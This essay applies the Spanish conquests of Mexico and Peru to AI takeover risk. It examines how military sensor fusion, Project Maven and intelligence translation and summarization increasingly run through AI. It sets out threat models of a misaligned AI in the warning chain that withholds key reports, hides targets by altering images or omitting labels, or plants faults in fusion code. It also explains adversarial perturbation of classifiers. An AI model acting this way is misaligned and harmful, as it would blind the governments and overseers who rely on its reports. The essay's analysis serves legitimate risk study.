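# When defenders' intelligence and communications run through AI systems

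## The conquistador comparison and the advantages of modern states

In writing on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), a takeover means that AI systems gain control of human societies against people's will. No takeover has happened, so some writers look for precedents, often citing the Spanish conquests of the Aztec empire in Mexico (1519–1521) and the Inca empire in Peru (from 1532). In each case a few hundred outsiders brought down a ruler who commanded tens of thousands of soldiers. The usual reply is that modern states know far more about their surroundings than Aztec or Inca rulers could. Some respond that much of this knowledge now reaches governments through AI, so an AI system with its own aims could withhold or distort the information that should warn them. How well the conquests support either side depends on what happened in Mexico and Peru, much of which popular accounts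 get wrong.

### A small force with modest advantages

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo used the conquests to argue about how much power a would-be conqueror needs. He wrote for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, and warned that he was not a historian. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, and ruled it two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and soon captured its ruler, Atahualpa. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, usually had about a thousand European soldiers. By 1513 he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean from richer and more populous opponents, some of whom had more cannon than he did.

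Three astonishing conquerors from the same corner of Europe within a generation looked to Kokotajlo like a pattern with a common cause, whereas one would have proved little, since history has plenty of them. Part of the cause was technology, though he thought the Spanish and Portuguese lead was not overwhelming. He guessed that the rest was strategic and diplomatic skill, which the invaders had gained by meeting and subduing strangers before. Their opponents had no such experience. He imagined Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it and leaving. He doubted that they would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better than Cortés did.

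He concluded that an AI takeover would not require god-like machines. Somewhat better software might be enough, and his examples include drone piloting, cyberwarfare, propaganda and "data analysis for military intelligence". He also suggested that the conflict might set people against other people with AI advisers, and that the advisers might end up as the real rulers.

Several readers, including Matthew Barnett, objected that disease explained most of the Spaniards' success. Kokotajlo first added a caveat that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos and disruption, then withdrew it after reading three long histories. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion had not changed. The dispute depends on what an epidemic does to a state. If it only reduces the population, the Spaniards would still have been vastly outnumbered even after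 nine-tenths of the people had died, and their success still needs explaining. If it also kills the officials and commanders who hold the state together, the survivors may be unable to act as a state, and a small band of invaders could beat them without special abilities.

The objection seems stronger for Peru than for Mexico. Before Pizarro's march, an epidemic had swept the Inca lands and a civil war had followed. In Mexico, smallpox spread only after Cortés had reached the capital, Tenochtitlan, and fought his way out. In *Burying the White Gods*, the historian Camilla Townsend (2003) also doubts that disease decided the Mexican war, because it weakened Cortés's local allies as well as his enemies.

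The other half of the objection concerns those allies. By Kokotajlo's own figures, the army that made the final assault on Tenochtitlan contained about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 indigenous warriors, so it was not a small force. He considers the alliances a triumph of diplomacy. Townsend agrees that the Spaniards would have starved or died without them, but she explains the alliances mostly by fear and calculations of Spanish strength. The Tlaxcalans, the most important allies, made peace after Cortés had burned more than ten of their villages. Other towns joined the Spaniards as they saw ships bring more men, horses and powder. Seven ships arrived in mid-1520 and three more early in 1521.

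Her account weakens both sides' arguments. She sees "a huge divide" in military capability and thinks that Cortés, or some expedition soon after him, was bound to win. If she is right, disease did not decide the outcome, but the Spanish advantage was also large, so the Mexican case offers less support than Kokotajlo hoped for the idea that a slightly superior AI could do the same.

### What Moctezuma and Atahualpa knew

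Townsend disputes the popular story that the Aztec emperor Moctezuma took Cortés for the returning god Quetzalcoatl and became unable to act. She finds no meaningful evidence that anyone in Mexico told a story of Quetzalcoatl's return before the conquest. The story's elements appear separately in documents from the following decades and come together only in the 1560s, in the work of the friar Bernardino de Sahagún and his indigenous students. Cortés never wrote that anyone took him for a god, though he had good reason to boast of it.

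Moctezuma gathered intelligence on the Spaniards. After his people first sighted a Spanish ship in 1517, he posted watchers along the coast. When Cortés landed, Moctezuma sent court painters to record the numbers of men, boats and "deer", as the Aztecs called the horses. As the Spaniards marched inland, some messengers were reaching him with reports while others were still setting out. Cortés noticed Moctezuma's men in every town he passed through. Bernal Díaz, one of Cortés's soldiers, recalled that when the Spaniards reached the capital, the emperor asked them to skip their sermon on Christianity because he had already heard it so many times in reports. In most accounts, Cortés learned from Moctezuma in the spring of 1520 that a rival Spanish army had landed on the coast to arrest him.

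This account calls for some caution because no indigenous account survives from the 1520s or 1530s. The old men who spoke to Sahagún's students in the 1550s had been young warriors in 1520 and did not sit on the emperor's council. But Cortés and Díaz were there, and their recollections are consistent with what is described here.

Moctezuma fell short in making sense of what he saw. Townsend relates that he summoned priests and sages from across the kingdom to search their libraries for clues about the strangers, but they found nothing. One man did warn that the first explorers had come only to scout a route and that others would follow. Beyond counting the men who had landed, Moctezuma had no way to learn how many more were still across the ocean. The Spaniards came from Europe, where printers had been publishing books about the New World for over a decade. The German artist Albrecht Dürer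 admired Aztec treasures at an exhibition in Brussels in July 1520, more than a year before Tenochtitlan fell.

Better information might not have saved Moctezuma. Townsend argues that he let Cortés into the city because he understood his situation quite well. He knew that the Spaniards won battles in the open and that heavy losses on the outskirts of his capital would lead his subject peoples to revolt. Townsend infers this from his actions, since his words survive only as Spaniards recorded them, but it explains those actions better than cowardice does. She also doubts that Cortés seized him a week after arriving and then governed through him for months, as Cortés claimed and many retellings repeat. The better evidence puts the arrest in April 1520. Until then, the two men were probably studying each other.

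Inca Peru had its own system for carrying information. Hernando Pizarro's *Letter to the Royal Audience of Santo Domingo*, written around 1533, reported that no roads in Christendom matched those the Incas had built through the mountains, and that storekeepers kept exact accounts on knotted cords. Runners called chasquis carried messages along the roads in relays, each covering a short stretch. Word travelled well enough that when Atahualpa was fighting his brother Huascar for the throne, he learned in the north that his generals had captured Huascar near Cuzco, far to the south, and could send back the order to kill him.

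Atahualpa also had good warning of the Spaniards. The anthropologist R. Alan Covey (2019), in *Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca*, points out that the encounter of 16 November 1532 was an ambush, not a battle. The two sides had exchanged messages throughout the Spanish march into the highlands, and Pizarro used the appearance of diplomacy to set the trap. Atahualpa came into the town of Cajamarca with an unarmed or lightly armed retinue while most of his veterans waited outside. He found the plaza empty and sent people into the surrounding buildings, where they discovered the Spaniards hiding. He then summoned the Spaniards out and demanded compensation for what they had plundered.

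Hernando Pizarro, Francisco's brother, who took part in the attack, recorded an explanation for why Atahualpa walked in. At their first meeting, Atahualpa told him that a chief on the coast had sent word that the Spaniards were "bad people and not good for war". After his capture, when the Spaniards asked why he had shown such pride, Atahualpa replied that the captain he had sent to meet them had told him they were not warriors. The captain had noticed that they unsaddled their horses at night, and had said that 200 men could defeat them all. Atahualpa added that both the captain and the chief had deceived him.

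This is a conqueror's report of what a prisoner said through an interpreter, and the prisoner had a reason to blame his subordinates. It does not establish that the captain lied. He may have seen a short column of tired men and honestly misjudged it. According to a Spanish eyewitness, Pizarro's own indigenous messenger also gave Atahualpa's uncle a fairly accurate description of the horses, swords and guns, but the Incas dismissed it because the strangers were so few. If that happened, they rejected a sound warning in favor of a more comfortable one, though they had some excuse for distrusting a man who worked for Pizarro. Underestimating the Spaniards had serious consequences. The Incas did not try to stop them in the mountain passes, where Hernando Pizarro thought Inca troops could very easily have done so.

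Atahualpa also seems not to have known what had happened to Moctezuma twelve years earlier. This is an argument from silence, but the reports he mentioned, which came from the Peruvian coast and his own envoy, did not hint at Mexico. It is also hard to see why he would have entered an enclosed square almost unprotected if he had heard the story. The contrast with Pizarro is easy to overstate, though. Kokotajlo presumes that Pizarro learned from Cortés, and perhaps he did, but Pizarro also had examples closer to home. Covey notes that taking noble hostages was an old Iberian practice, and that Spanish forces had captured the king of France in 1525 and forced the pope's surrender in 1527.

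### Who controlled the translation

Neither invader could speak to the people he meant to conquer, and in both countries the interpreters travelled with the invaders. Cortés understood only Spanish, as the Center for History and New Media notes in a teaching essay. His first official interpreter was Jerónimo de Aguilar, a Spaniard who, according to the American Historical Association's *Who Was Malinche*, had lived among Maya speakers and knew their language. But the Aztecs spoke Nahuatl. In 1519 the Spaniards discovered that a young woman whom local people had given them spoke both Maya and Nahuatl. They called her doña Marina, and Nahuatl speakers called her Malintzin. She translated an Aztec envoy's words from Nahuatl into Maya, Aguilar translated them from Maya into Spanish, and the answer went back through both of them. Within months, as the World History Encyclopedia's *La Malinche*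 recounts, she had learned enough Spanish to make Aguilar unnecessary.

Cortés could therefore decide what the Aztecs heard from him, and Moctezuma had no interpreter of his own to check it against. Crediting Malintzin with secretly directing the conquest would go too far. Roberto Valdeón's *Doña Marina/La Malinche* criticises translation scholars for using her name impressionistically and turning her into something close to a fictional character. Historians cannot even be sure what she was called before the Spaniards baptised her. The Spaniards also depended on her. Townsend observes that they had a single translator to tell them what was happening in a city of a quarter of a million people, while Moctezuma's people could still watch every move the Spaniards made.

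In Peru the best-known interpreter is Felipillo, a youth from the coast. Before the attack at Cajamarca a friar explained Christianity to Atahualpa, and the chronicler Garcilaso de la Vega claimed that Felipillo translated the Trinity as three gods and one God, making four. Garcilaso wrote decades later, and accounts differ on whether Felipillo was the interpreter present. An older narrative history, reproduced in History Weblog's *Incan Emperor Enters Pizarro's Kill Zone* (2012), repeats the tale but adds that Atahualpa understood perfectly that he was being told to give up his sceptre. The University of Stirling's *The Christian Book Episode* says that messages in those first months probably passed through several people, some of whom spoke the Inca language as their second or third. It also suggests that Spanish writers may have invented the scene in which Atahualpa throws away the friar's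 book, to persuade their emperor that Peru needed civilising.

So there is little reason to think that the Inca lost Peru because of a mistranslated sermon. If Atahualpa's complaint is genuine, the damage came through his own envoy and a chief among his subjects, both of whom he could understand without an interpreter.

### The reply, and the rejoinder to it

This history makes the case for modern states look strong. Satellites would have shown Moctezuma the ships while they were still at sea. A government in Lima would learn within minutes that someone had kidnapped the ruler of Mexico. Its analysts would have many books on the kidnappers' methods, and it could employ its own translators. Moctezuma faced people from an unknown continent, but the states that might face a hostile AI system have companies within their borders that build and study such systems. The argument requires only that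 modern governments can see and compare more than Moctezuma could, not that they are wiser.

The rejoinder accepts all of this and asks what the seeing and comparing run on. As an argument it has four premises:

1. The advantage of modern defenders lies largely in their information channels.
2. Those channels increasingly depend on AI.
3. A misaligned system in the channels could corrupt what they carry.
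4. The people who rely on the channels would often fail to notice.

"Defenders" means the governments, armed forces, intelligence services and other institutions that would have to notice an attempted takeover and resist it. If the premises hold, defenders could lose the advantage the reply relies on during a conflict with AI, when they would need it. The argument would then remove one reason for confidence, but others may remain, so it would not show that a takeover is likely or that an attempt would succeed.

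The conquests already cast some doubt on the first premise. Moctezuma had a steady flow of accurate reports and lost anyway, chiefly to steel, horses and an enormous coalition. Modern states have a great deal besides information, including armies, power stations and physical control of the buildings where AI systems run. In Peru, however, Atahualpa had tens of thousands of soldiers camped about a league from Cajamarca, and they made no difference because he had decided that the visitors were weak. Material strength helps only if somebody decides in time to use it. This claim is more modest than the first premise, but it is enough for the rejoinder and is probably the version to keep.

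The following sections test premises two to four. The second depends on what armed forces and intelligence services now use. The third depends on whether AI systems have the opportunity to corrupt a channel and whether they behave in ways that suggest they would. The fourth is largely a matter of psychology, including automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants.

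The warning chain is the series of steps that information passes through between an event and a decision: sensing, fusion (combining several sensors' data into one estimate), translation, analysis, routing and briefing. Moctezuma's coast-watchers did the sensing, his messengers did the routing, and the sages in their libraries did the analysis. Because the steps follow one another, a fault late in the chain can waste good work done earlier. Atahualpa's captain stood among the Spaniards and saw their horses himself, but the judgement he brought back was wrong. The coastal chief's message agreed with that judgement, which must have looked like confirmation.

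A bad report like the captain's could also have three different causes. If he misjudged the Spaniards, he made an error. If Pizarro had bribed him, an enemy would have controlled what Atahualpa was told, and the nearest modern equivalent is hacking, where a human attacker turns a system to the attacker's purposes. If he had wanted Atahualpa to fall for reasons of his own, he would resemble a misaligned system, meaning an AI system that pursues an objective other than the one its developers or users intended. These cases can overlap, since an attacker might tamper with a system's training to give it such an objective, and any single false report could look the same in all three. But the differences affect what defenders can expect. Errors may cluster in bad places, but nothing times them to do the most harm. Hacking leaves an intrusion that defenders can find and a vulnerability they can fix.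 A misaligned system could report accurately for years and withhold one piece of information, using only the access its users had given it.

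## Sensors and the fused picture

The rejoinder's second premise is that defenders' information channels increasingly depend on AI. For sensing, this turns on whether the software between the sensor and the commander's screen increasingly uses AI. Moctezuma's coast-watchers described what they had seen themselves, but a modern commander usually looks at a map on which software has combined readings from many sensors and left out most of the raw data.

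### From signal to screen

Suppose a column of mobile missile launchers leaves its base at night. A radar satellite passes overhead, a drone films the road with an infrared camera, and a ground station intercepts the drivers' radio traffic. Six steps turn these signals into symbols on a map, although real systems often merge or reorder some steps.

Detection comes first. A radar receives echoes from hills, rain and birds as well as from vehicles, so its software compares each echo with the background and keeps those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches fainter targets but lets through more false alarms. Later steps can't use echoes below the threshold unless somebody has stored the raw recording. Radars have long used fixed statistical rules for detection. Finding a vehicle in video is harder and usually relies on machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from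 labelled examples.

Classification gives the object a label, such as "launcher" or "lorry". In images, a single learned model often does both detection and classification. In the Maven Smart System, the US military's main platform for fusing data and finding targets, the result appears as a yellow box on the user's screen, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. A typical classifier computes a score for every label it has and passes on the label with the highest score. It often doesn't pass on the other scores, so the user may never learn that "bus" scored almost as high. An object unlike anything in the training examples gets the nearest available label, or none.

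The satellite's echo and the drone's hot spot may come from the same launcher, and the software decides whether they do in a step called association. It predicts where each known object should be and draws a region, called a gate, around that point. If a new detection falls inside the gate, the software matches it to the object. If it falls outside, the software either records a new object or discards the detection as noise. A wrong match can make the software count two launchers as one, and a missed match can make it count one launcher as two.

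Tracking joins the matched detections into a path with a speed and a heading. Many trackers use some version of this rule:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the new measurement gets. With K near 1, the estimate jumps to the launcher's last measured position. With K near 0, the track continues along its predicted path, whatever the launcher is doing. After updating the estimate, the software no longer needs the individual measurement and often discards it.

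Fusion then merges the evidence from all the sensors, and the display shows the resulting estimate on a map. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* describes how, in the project's early days, a separate Navy and Marine Corps tool called Minotaur worked out each object's coordinates and plotted them. Users of today's platform can switch types of data on and off, so a correct detection may be in a layer that a user has hidden.

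Machine learning is best established in detecting and classifying objects in images. In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) wrote that systems for fusing many sensors' reports on many targets were only just starting to use it. Language models have since been added at the end of the process. CSIS cites Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief, as saying that these models can process thousands of detections and find patterns in them over time. A commander may therefore read one learned model's summary of objects that another learned model detected, with ordinary statistical methods combining the sensor reports in between.

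Some data are now discarded before they leave the sensor. Project Ploughshares' *The AI-enhanced kill chain* cites a 2021 American exercise in which satellites sent compact, machine-readable estimates of where a target might be instead of high-definition pictures. This is much faster, but an analyst who doubts the estimate may have no picture to look at.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, describes such systems in the institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* as chains of algorithms whose flaws feed into one another. That is a fair worry, though a chain can also remove errors. For example, a tracker will usually drop a "launcher" that appears in only one frame of video.

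### What three sensors are worth together

Combining uncertain reports is a problem in probability, and Bayes' theorem gives the rule. It is simplest in odds:

odds after the reports = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × L₃

Each L is a likelihood ratio. It measures how many times more often a sensor gives this report during an attack than otherwise.

If the prior probability of attack is 1 in 1,000, the odds are 1 to 999. Three sensors then report "attack", and each report multiplies the odds of attack by 20. The first brings them to 20 to 999, a probability of 2 per cent. The second brings them to 400 to 999, or 29 per cent, and the third to 8,000 to 999, or about 89 per cent. Combining three mediocre sensors has raised the probability of attack from 0.1 per cent to about 89 per cent, which is why armed forces want fusion so much.

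Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the sensors' errors are independent, meaning that a false alarm from one doesn't make a false alarm from another more likely. If a single model labels all three feeds and the same flaw produced all three reports, the second and third reports add no evidence. The correct probability is then still 2 per cent, but software that assumed independence would display 89 per cent.

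The same multiplication can lead people to dismiss a sound suspicion. Suppose a human source has convinced an officer that an attack is as likely as not. Three sensors then report that all is quiet, and each report favours "no attack" by 20 to 1. Multiplying those odds lowers the probability of an attack from one half to 1 in 8,001. But if one faulty or dishonest program wrote all three reports, they give the officer almost no reason to relax.

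Better AI would not remove this difficulty. Geist and Blumenthal argue that every fusion method is limited by its assumptions, and that wrong assumptions would mislead even a superintelligent system. They add that exact calculation is impractical with many sensors and targets. Real systems therefore use approximations, which an adversary who understands them could exploit.

### How far the dependence has gone

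Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to search drone footage automatically. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir built, grew out of that effort. CSIS reports that US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. A user can select a detected target, compare the aircraft or missiles that could strike it by time, distance and fuel, order the strike, and watch the effect, all in the same program.

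James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said in September that the Maven Smart System had grown from about 50,000 users in January to over 100,000 (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). From 1 October the Marine Corps told units at every level to give authorised personnel their own accounts (Vincent 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). At the same event as Mazol, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that Maven had helped to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran, or about 340 a day. The total matches a White House count from April, which included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air defence targets (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

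Stanley also says that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). This may be the most important claim for the rejoinder, because ten separate systems are harder to corrupt than one. But replacing them does not remove the sensors behind them, and officials have an interest in making the change sound complete. The U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* reports more specifically that Maven automates tasks soldiers used to perform on an older command-post system.

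Most of this concerns finding targets to strike, which is a different task from warning a government that it is under attack. But the command responsible for North American air defence also uses Maven. Its spokesperson told DefenseScoop that it intended to expand that use in support of "our homeland defense mission" (*DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026).

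All these figures come from people who run the programme or use it. They measure access better than dependence, because an account holder may log in daily or once a month, and much of the platform is ordinary software for moving and displaying data. "Helped to strike" also does not mean that a machine-learning model found the target, since many of Iran's bases had been on American maps for years. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that AI was not running the war, although viewers of a Pentagon demonstration had concluded that it was.

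The military may be unable to say how much it relies on AI. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) is about Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by an American strike in Iraq in February 2024. Central Command's technology chief had said that machine learning helped identify targets for that night's strikes. Asked about al-Rawi's death, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had been used, then that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the AI-assisted strikes. If the command really can't know, investigators would struggle to trace a false picture back to the model that produced it.

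There is little outside evidence on quality. CSIS says Maven speeds up decisions without sacrificing rigour, but its figures are about speed and staffing. It reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the Iraq war. An army that cut its staff on that basis would have few people left to do the work by hand. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate. He describes a 2019 raid in Syria in which Maven's software picked out a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers driving home, but the US military rejected his claim.

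The Pentagon's internal checks have not grown with the system. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. The Pentagon has also halved the staff of its main weapons-testing office, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*.

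The United States is the best-documented case, but others have similar tools. NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025, according to the Wikipedia article *Project Maven*. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* describes how Ukraine used another Palantir product, MetaConstellation, to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence during the liberation of Kherson. China's leadership made "intelligentization", the adoption of AI throughout its armed forces, an official goal in 2020. Public evidence of what China has fielded is weaker. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists a Chinese command model, ChatBIT, as demonstrated but not deployed.

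Much sensing still doesn't need machine learning. Radars can detect and track aircraft with conventional signal processing, and people can look at photographs. *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), from the American think tank SCSP, credits human image analysts with identifying Osama bin Laden's compound and with work on ballistic missile warning. But satellites collect too many images for people to review them all. In 2022 the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images, so keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts. Without AI, defenders could still examine places they already suspected, but they could not search everywhere, and an attempted takeover might well begin somewhere they were not watching.

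Dependence on AI is also different from dependence on one model. Anthropic supplied the language models in Maven until it fell out with the Pentagon early in 2026 over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. A senior official admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor". As of September, the department was set to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). So the Pentagon can get rid of a model it distrusts, but it needed months to do so, and it replaced that model with other AI models.

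The second premise therefore holds for searching large volumes of imagery and, increasingly, for the shared map where commanders see everything else, but it is much weaker for the sensors themselves.

### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

A working sensor does not help if the software behind it discards the signal. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile struck an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A battery of Patriot interceptor missiles protecting the nearby air base never engaged the Scud. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, traced the failure to how the software measured time.

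The Patriot's radar first searched its whole beam. When it detected something with the characteristics of a Scud, the software used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to calculate a gate, the area where the object should appear next. If the radar found the object there, that confirmed it was a Scud, and the system then processed only signals from inside the gate.

The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has endless digits, as one third does in decimals, and the system's 24-bit registers cut them off. The computer scientist Robert Skeel calculated in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that the stored value was too small by one part in 2²⁰, or about a millionth. After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the calculated time was therefore behind by 360,000 ÷ 2²⁰, or 0.3433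 seconds. A Scud moving at roughly 2,000 metres per second covers about 687 metres in that time.

GAO calculated how the error grew while a battery stayed switched on:

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of continuous running, the gate had moved so far that it missed a Scud altogether, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours.

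Skeel noticed that this does not quite explain the failure. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are wrong by nearly the same amount, the error cancels when the software subtracts one from the other. To cope with fast missiles, programmers had written a more accurate way of converting the clock's count, but they had not inserted it in all of the half a dozen or so places where the program needed it. The software was now subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one, which left the whole accumulated error in the result.

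People had several chances to catch the fault. Israeli crews recorded their Patriots' performance, and on 11 February their data showed the gate shifting by 20 per cent after eight hours. American commanders had not used their own recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down. The Army released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later it warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Switching a battery off and on would have reset the clock in about 90 seconds. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

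A correct gate might not have saved the barracks, since Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds. But this is still an unusually clear case of blinding. The radar worked and nobody intended the failure, yet the system discarded the signal it was built to find, and no alarm alerted the crew. In 2003 Patriot batteries made the opposite mistake and shot down friendly aircraft.

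The Patriot contained no machine learning, so the case is not evidence that AI makes such faults more likely. But it shows that a small omission is enough to cause one, since a single conversion routine was missing from some of the places that needed it. An AI system that wrote or edited fusion software could introduce a similar fault, by accident or on purpose, without ever handling a live signal. CSIS thinks AI coding tools may already help write Maven's software. At the time CSIS wrote, neither the government nor its contractors had said publicly whether they used such tools for it.

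### How learned classifiers fail

The Patriot's fault was an arithmetic error that an engineer could find and correct. Faults in a learned classifier are harder to find because no line of code defines what a launcher looks like. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model labels the examples correctly, but it does not guarantee that the model relies on the features a person would use. If every launcher in the examples stood in a forest, the model may rely partly on the trees to identify one.

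Simmons-Edler and colleagues call the result brittleness, a sharp drop in performance outside the training data, sometimes because of differences that a person would consider irrelevant. They also describe a less obvious case, in which developers train a model on many landscapes but test and adjust it only in temperate Europe. The model could then do badly in the tropics, even though its training data included them. Their paper argues for regulation and reports no new experiments, but figures from the US military are consistent with its account of brittleness.

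According to Air Force Times, an experimental Air Force targeting model in 2021 was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, while its stated confidence was 90 per cent. "It was confidently wrong," said Major General Daniel Simpson, who blamed the training data. Such false confidence is especially damaging when reports are fused. A confidence of 90 per cent means odds of 9 to 1 that the label is right, but based on the model's record, the odds were 3 to 1 that it was wrong. A fusion program that accepted the stated figure would overstate the odds by a factor of 27 before combining the report with any others.

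Maven's own figures are better, though not reassuring. In Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad conditions, its rate fell below 30 per cent. Air Force Times attributes the drop to weather and poor visibility, while Airwars connects it with desert terrain, where weather can quickly change the landscape. These figures are old for a system that changes so fast, and current models may do much better. Maven was reportedly about 80 per cent accurate in its first combat trials, which suggests that any single accuracy figure depends as much on the test conditions as on the model.

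Deliberate alteration is a separate problem, and a simple classifier shows why it works so well. The classifier multiplies each of a million pixels by a weight of plus or minus 0.01, adds up the results and reports "launcher" if the total is above zero. Random noise that changes every pixel by 0.01 mostly cancels out and moves the total by about 0.1. Someone who knows the weights can choose the direction of each change so that they all push the total the same way. The total then moves by 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 100, a thousand times as far, and the picture looks no more altered than it did with random noise. Real networks are more complicated, but over small changes they often behave enough like this one for the same method to work.

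An enemy on the ground cannot change the pixels in somebody else's satellite image and has to rely on paint, netting and decoys, but even these work. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones, said in 2026 that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. That is a developer's estimate, not a controlled test, but he has no obvious reason to understate how well his own technology works. A misaligned system inside the warning chain could hide a target without camouflage, by altering the image or leaving out the label.

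Human review is the usual safeguard, and in Maven people are supposed to validate the labels that the software assigns. Review catches false alarms better than misses. An analyst who clicks on a yellow box around a bus can see that it is a bus. But if the software fails to box a launcher, the analyst would have to find it unaided in a volume of imagery that, by Maxar's estimate, would take one person a lifetime to look through.

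## Translation and intelligence analysis

Satellites can photograph a missile launcher, but evidence of what its owners intend usually comes in words, such as an intercepted phone call or a stolen memo. Intelligence services collect far more of this material than their linguists and analysts can review. AI systems now review some of it, so the official who receives a finished report may be several steps away from the original words.

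### From intercept to report

Suppose a listening post records a call between two officers in a language that few people in the intelligence service speak. One officer says, "If the fuel comes by Thursday we might move the trucks, but not until Karim agrees." AI could handle every step between this recording and the report a minister receives.

Someone reading a transcript can't hear the officer's tone or the noise on the line, and usually can't tell which words the transcription software guessed. Sometimes the software writes down words that nobody spoke. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi, Mei and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's transcription model Whisper on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. About 1 per cent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that the model had invented. Of these inventions, 38 per cent were harmful, for example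 because they added violence. Long pauses made invention more likely, so transcripts of intercepted calls, where silence and noise are common, may be more prone to it. Even at 1 per cent, a million transcribed clips would include about 10,000 with invented passages.

Translation reduces each ambiguous expression to one meaning. Speakers of Chinese and Japanese often leave out the subject of a sentence, but English needs one, so the translator has to supply "we" or "they". In a report, that choice can change which army the reader thinks is moving. A careful human translator might note that the subject is unclear, but software often writes "we" without any note.

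Search and selection determine which of thousands of calls an analyst opens. The analyst sees the top of a ranked list and seldom looks at the bottom. A search for signs of an attack might rank the officers' call low because it mentions only fuel and trucks.

Selective reporting can mislead even when everything reported is accurate, and it did so long before AI. In August 1964 President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam after reports of a second attack on American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, later concluded that the second attack never happened. In a study declassified in 2005, he found that NSA staff had misread some intercepts and had omitted most of the relevant ones, which pointed to no attack, from their reports to officials.

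Better software might reduce intelligence failures. In late February 2026, an American missile hit a school in Iran and killed an estimated 120 children. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing a Los Angeles Times report, investigators found two central failures: staff had missed an intelligence analyst's note that the target was a school, and the military's systems did not share data with each other. A good search tool covering all those systems might have found the note.

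The next step is the summary, which for the officers' call might read, "The unit plans to move its trucks on Thursday." This leaves out the fuel, Karim and the word "might". *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) measured this kind of distortion by comparing 4,900 summaries from ten language models with the original scientific texts. Three of the models drew broader conclusions than the originals in 26 to 73 per cent of cases, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. The odds of an overly broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the language models' summaries as in summaries written by people. Intercepts differ from scientific papers, but both are full of qualifications that matter.

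Drafting puts the summary into the service's standard format. An analyst's rough draft often shows where the evidence is thin, because the writing becomes vague or a paragraph is missing. A language model, however, writes equally smooth prose whether it has ten good sources or one bad one. The reader may also be unable to tell what a source said from what the model added to connect two facts.

Intelligence Community Directive 203, the American standard for intelligence analysis, defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" as 80 to 95 per cent. Analysts must also state separately how much confidence they have in the judgement, which depends largely on their sources. An analyst who writes "likely" should have an estimate they can defend, but a model may write it mainly because similar reports often use the word at that point.

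Human analysts have had trouble with this too. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office that produced it, wrote in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what they had meant, they gave figures ranging from 20 to 80 per cent. Asking a language model the same question may be less informative, because its explanation may have little to do with how it chose the word.

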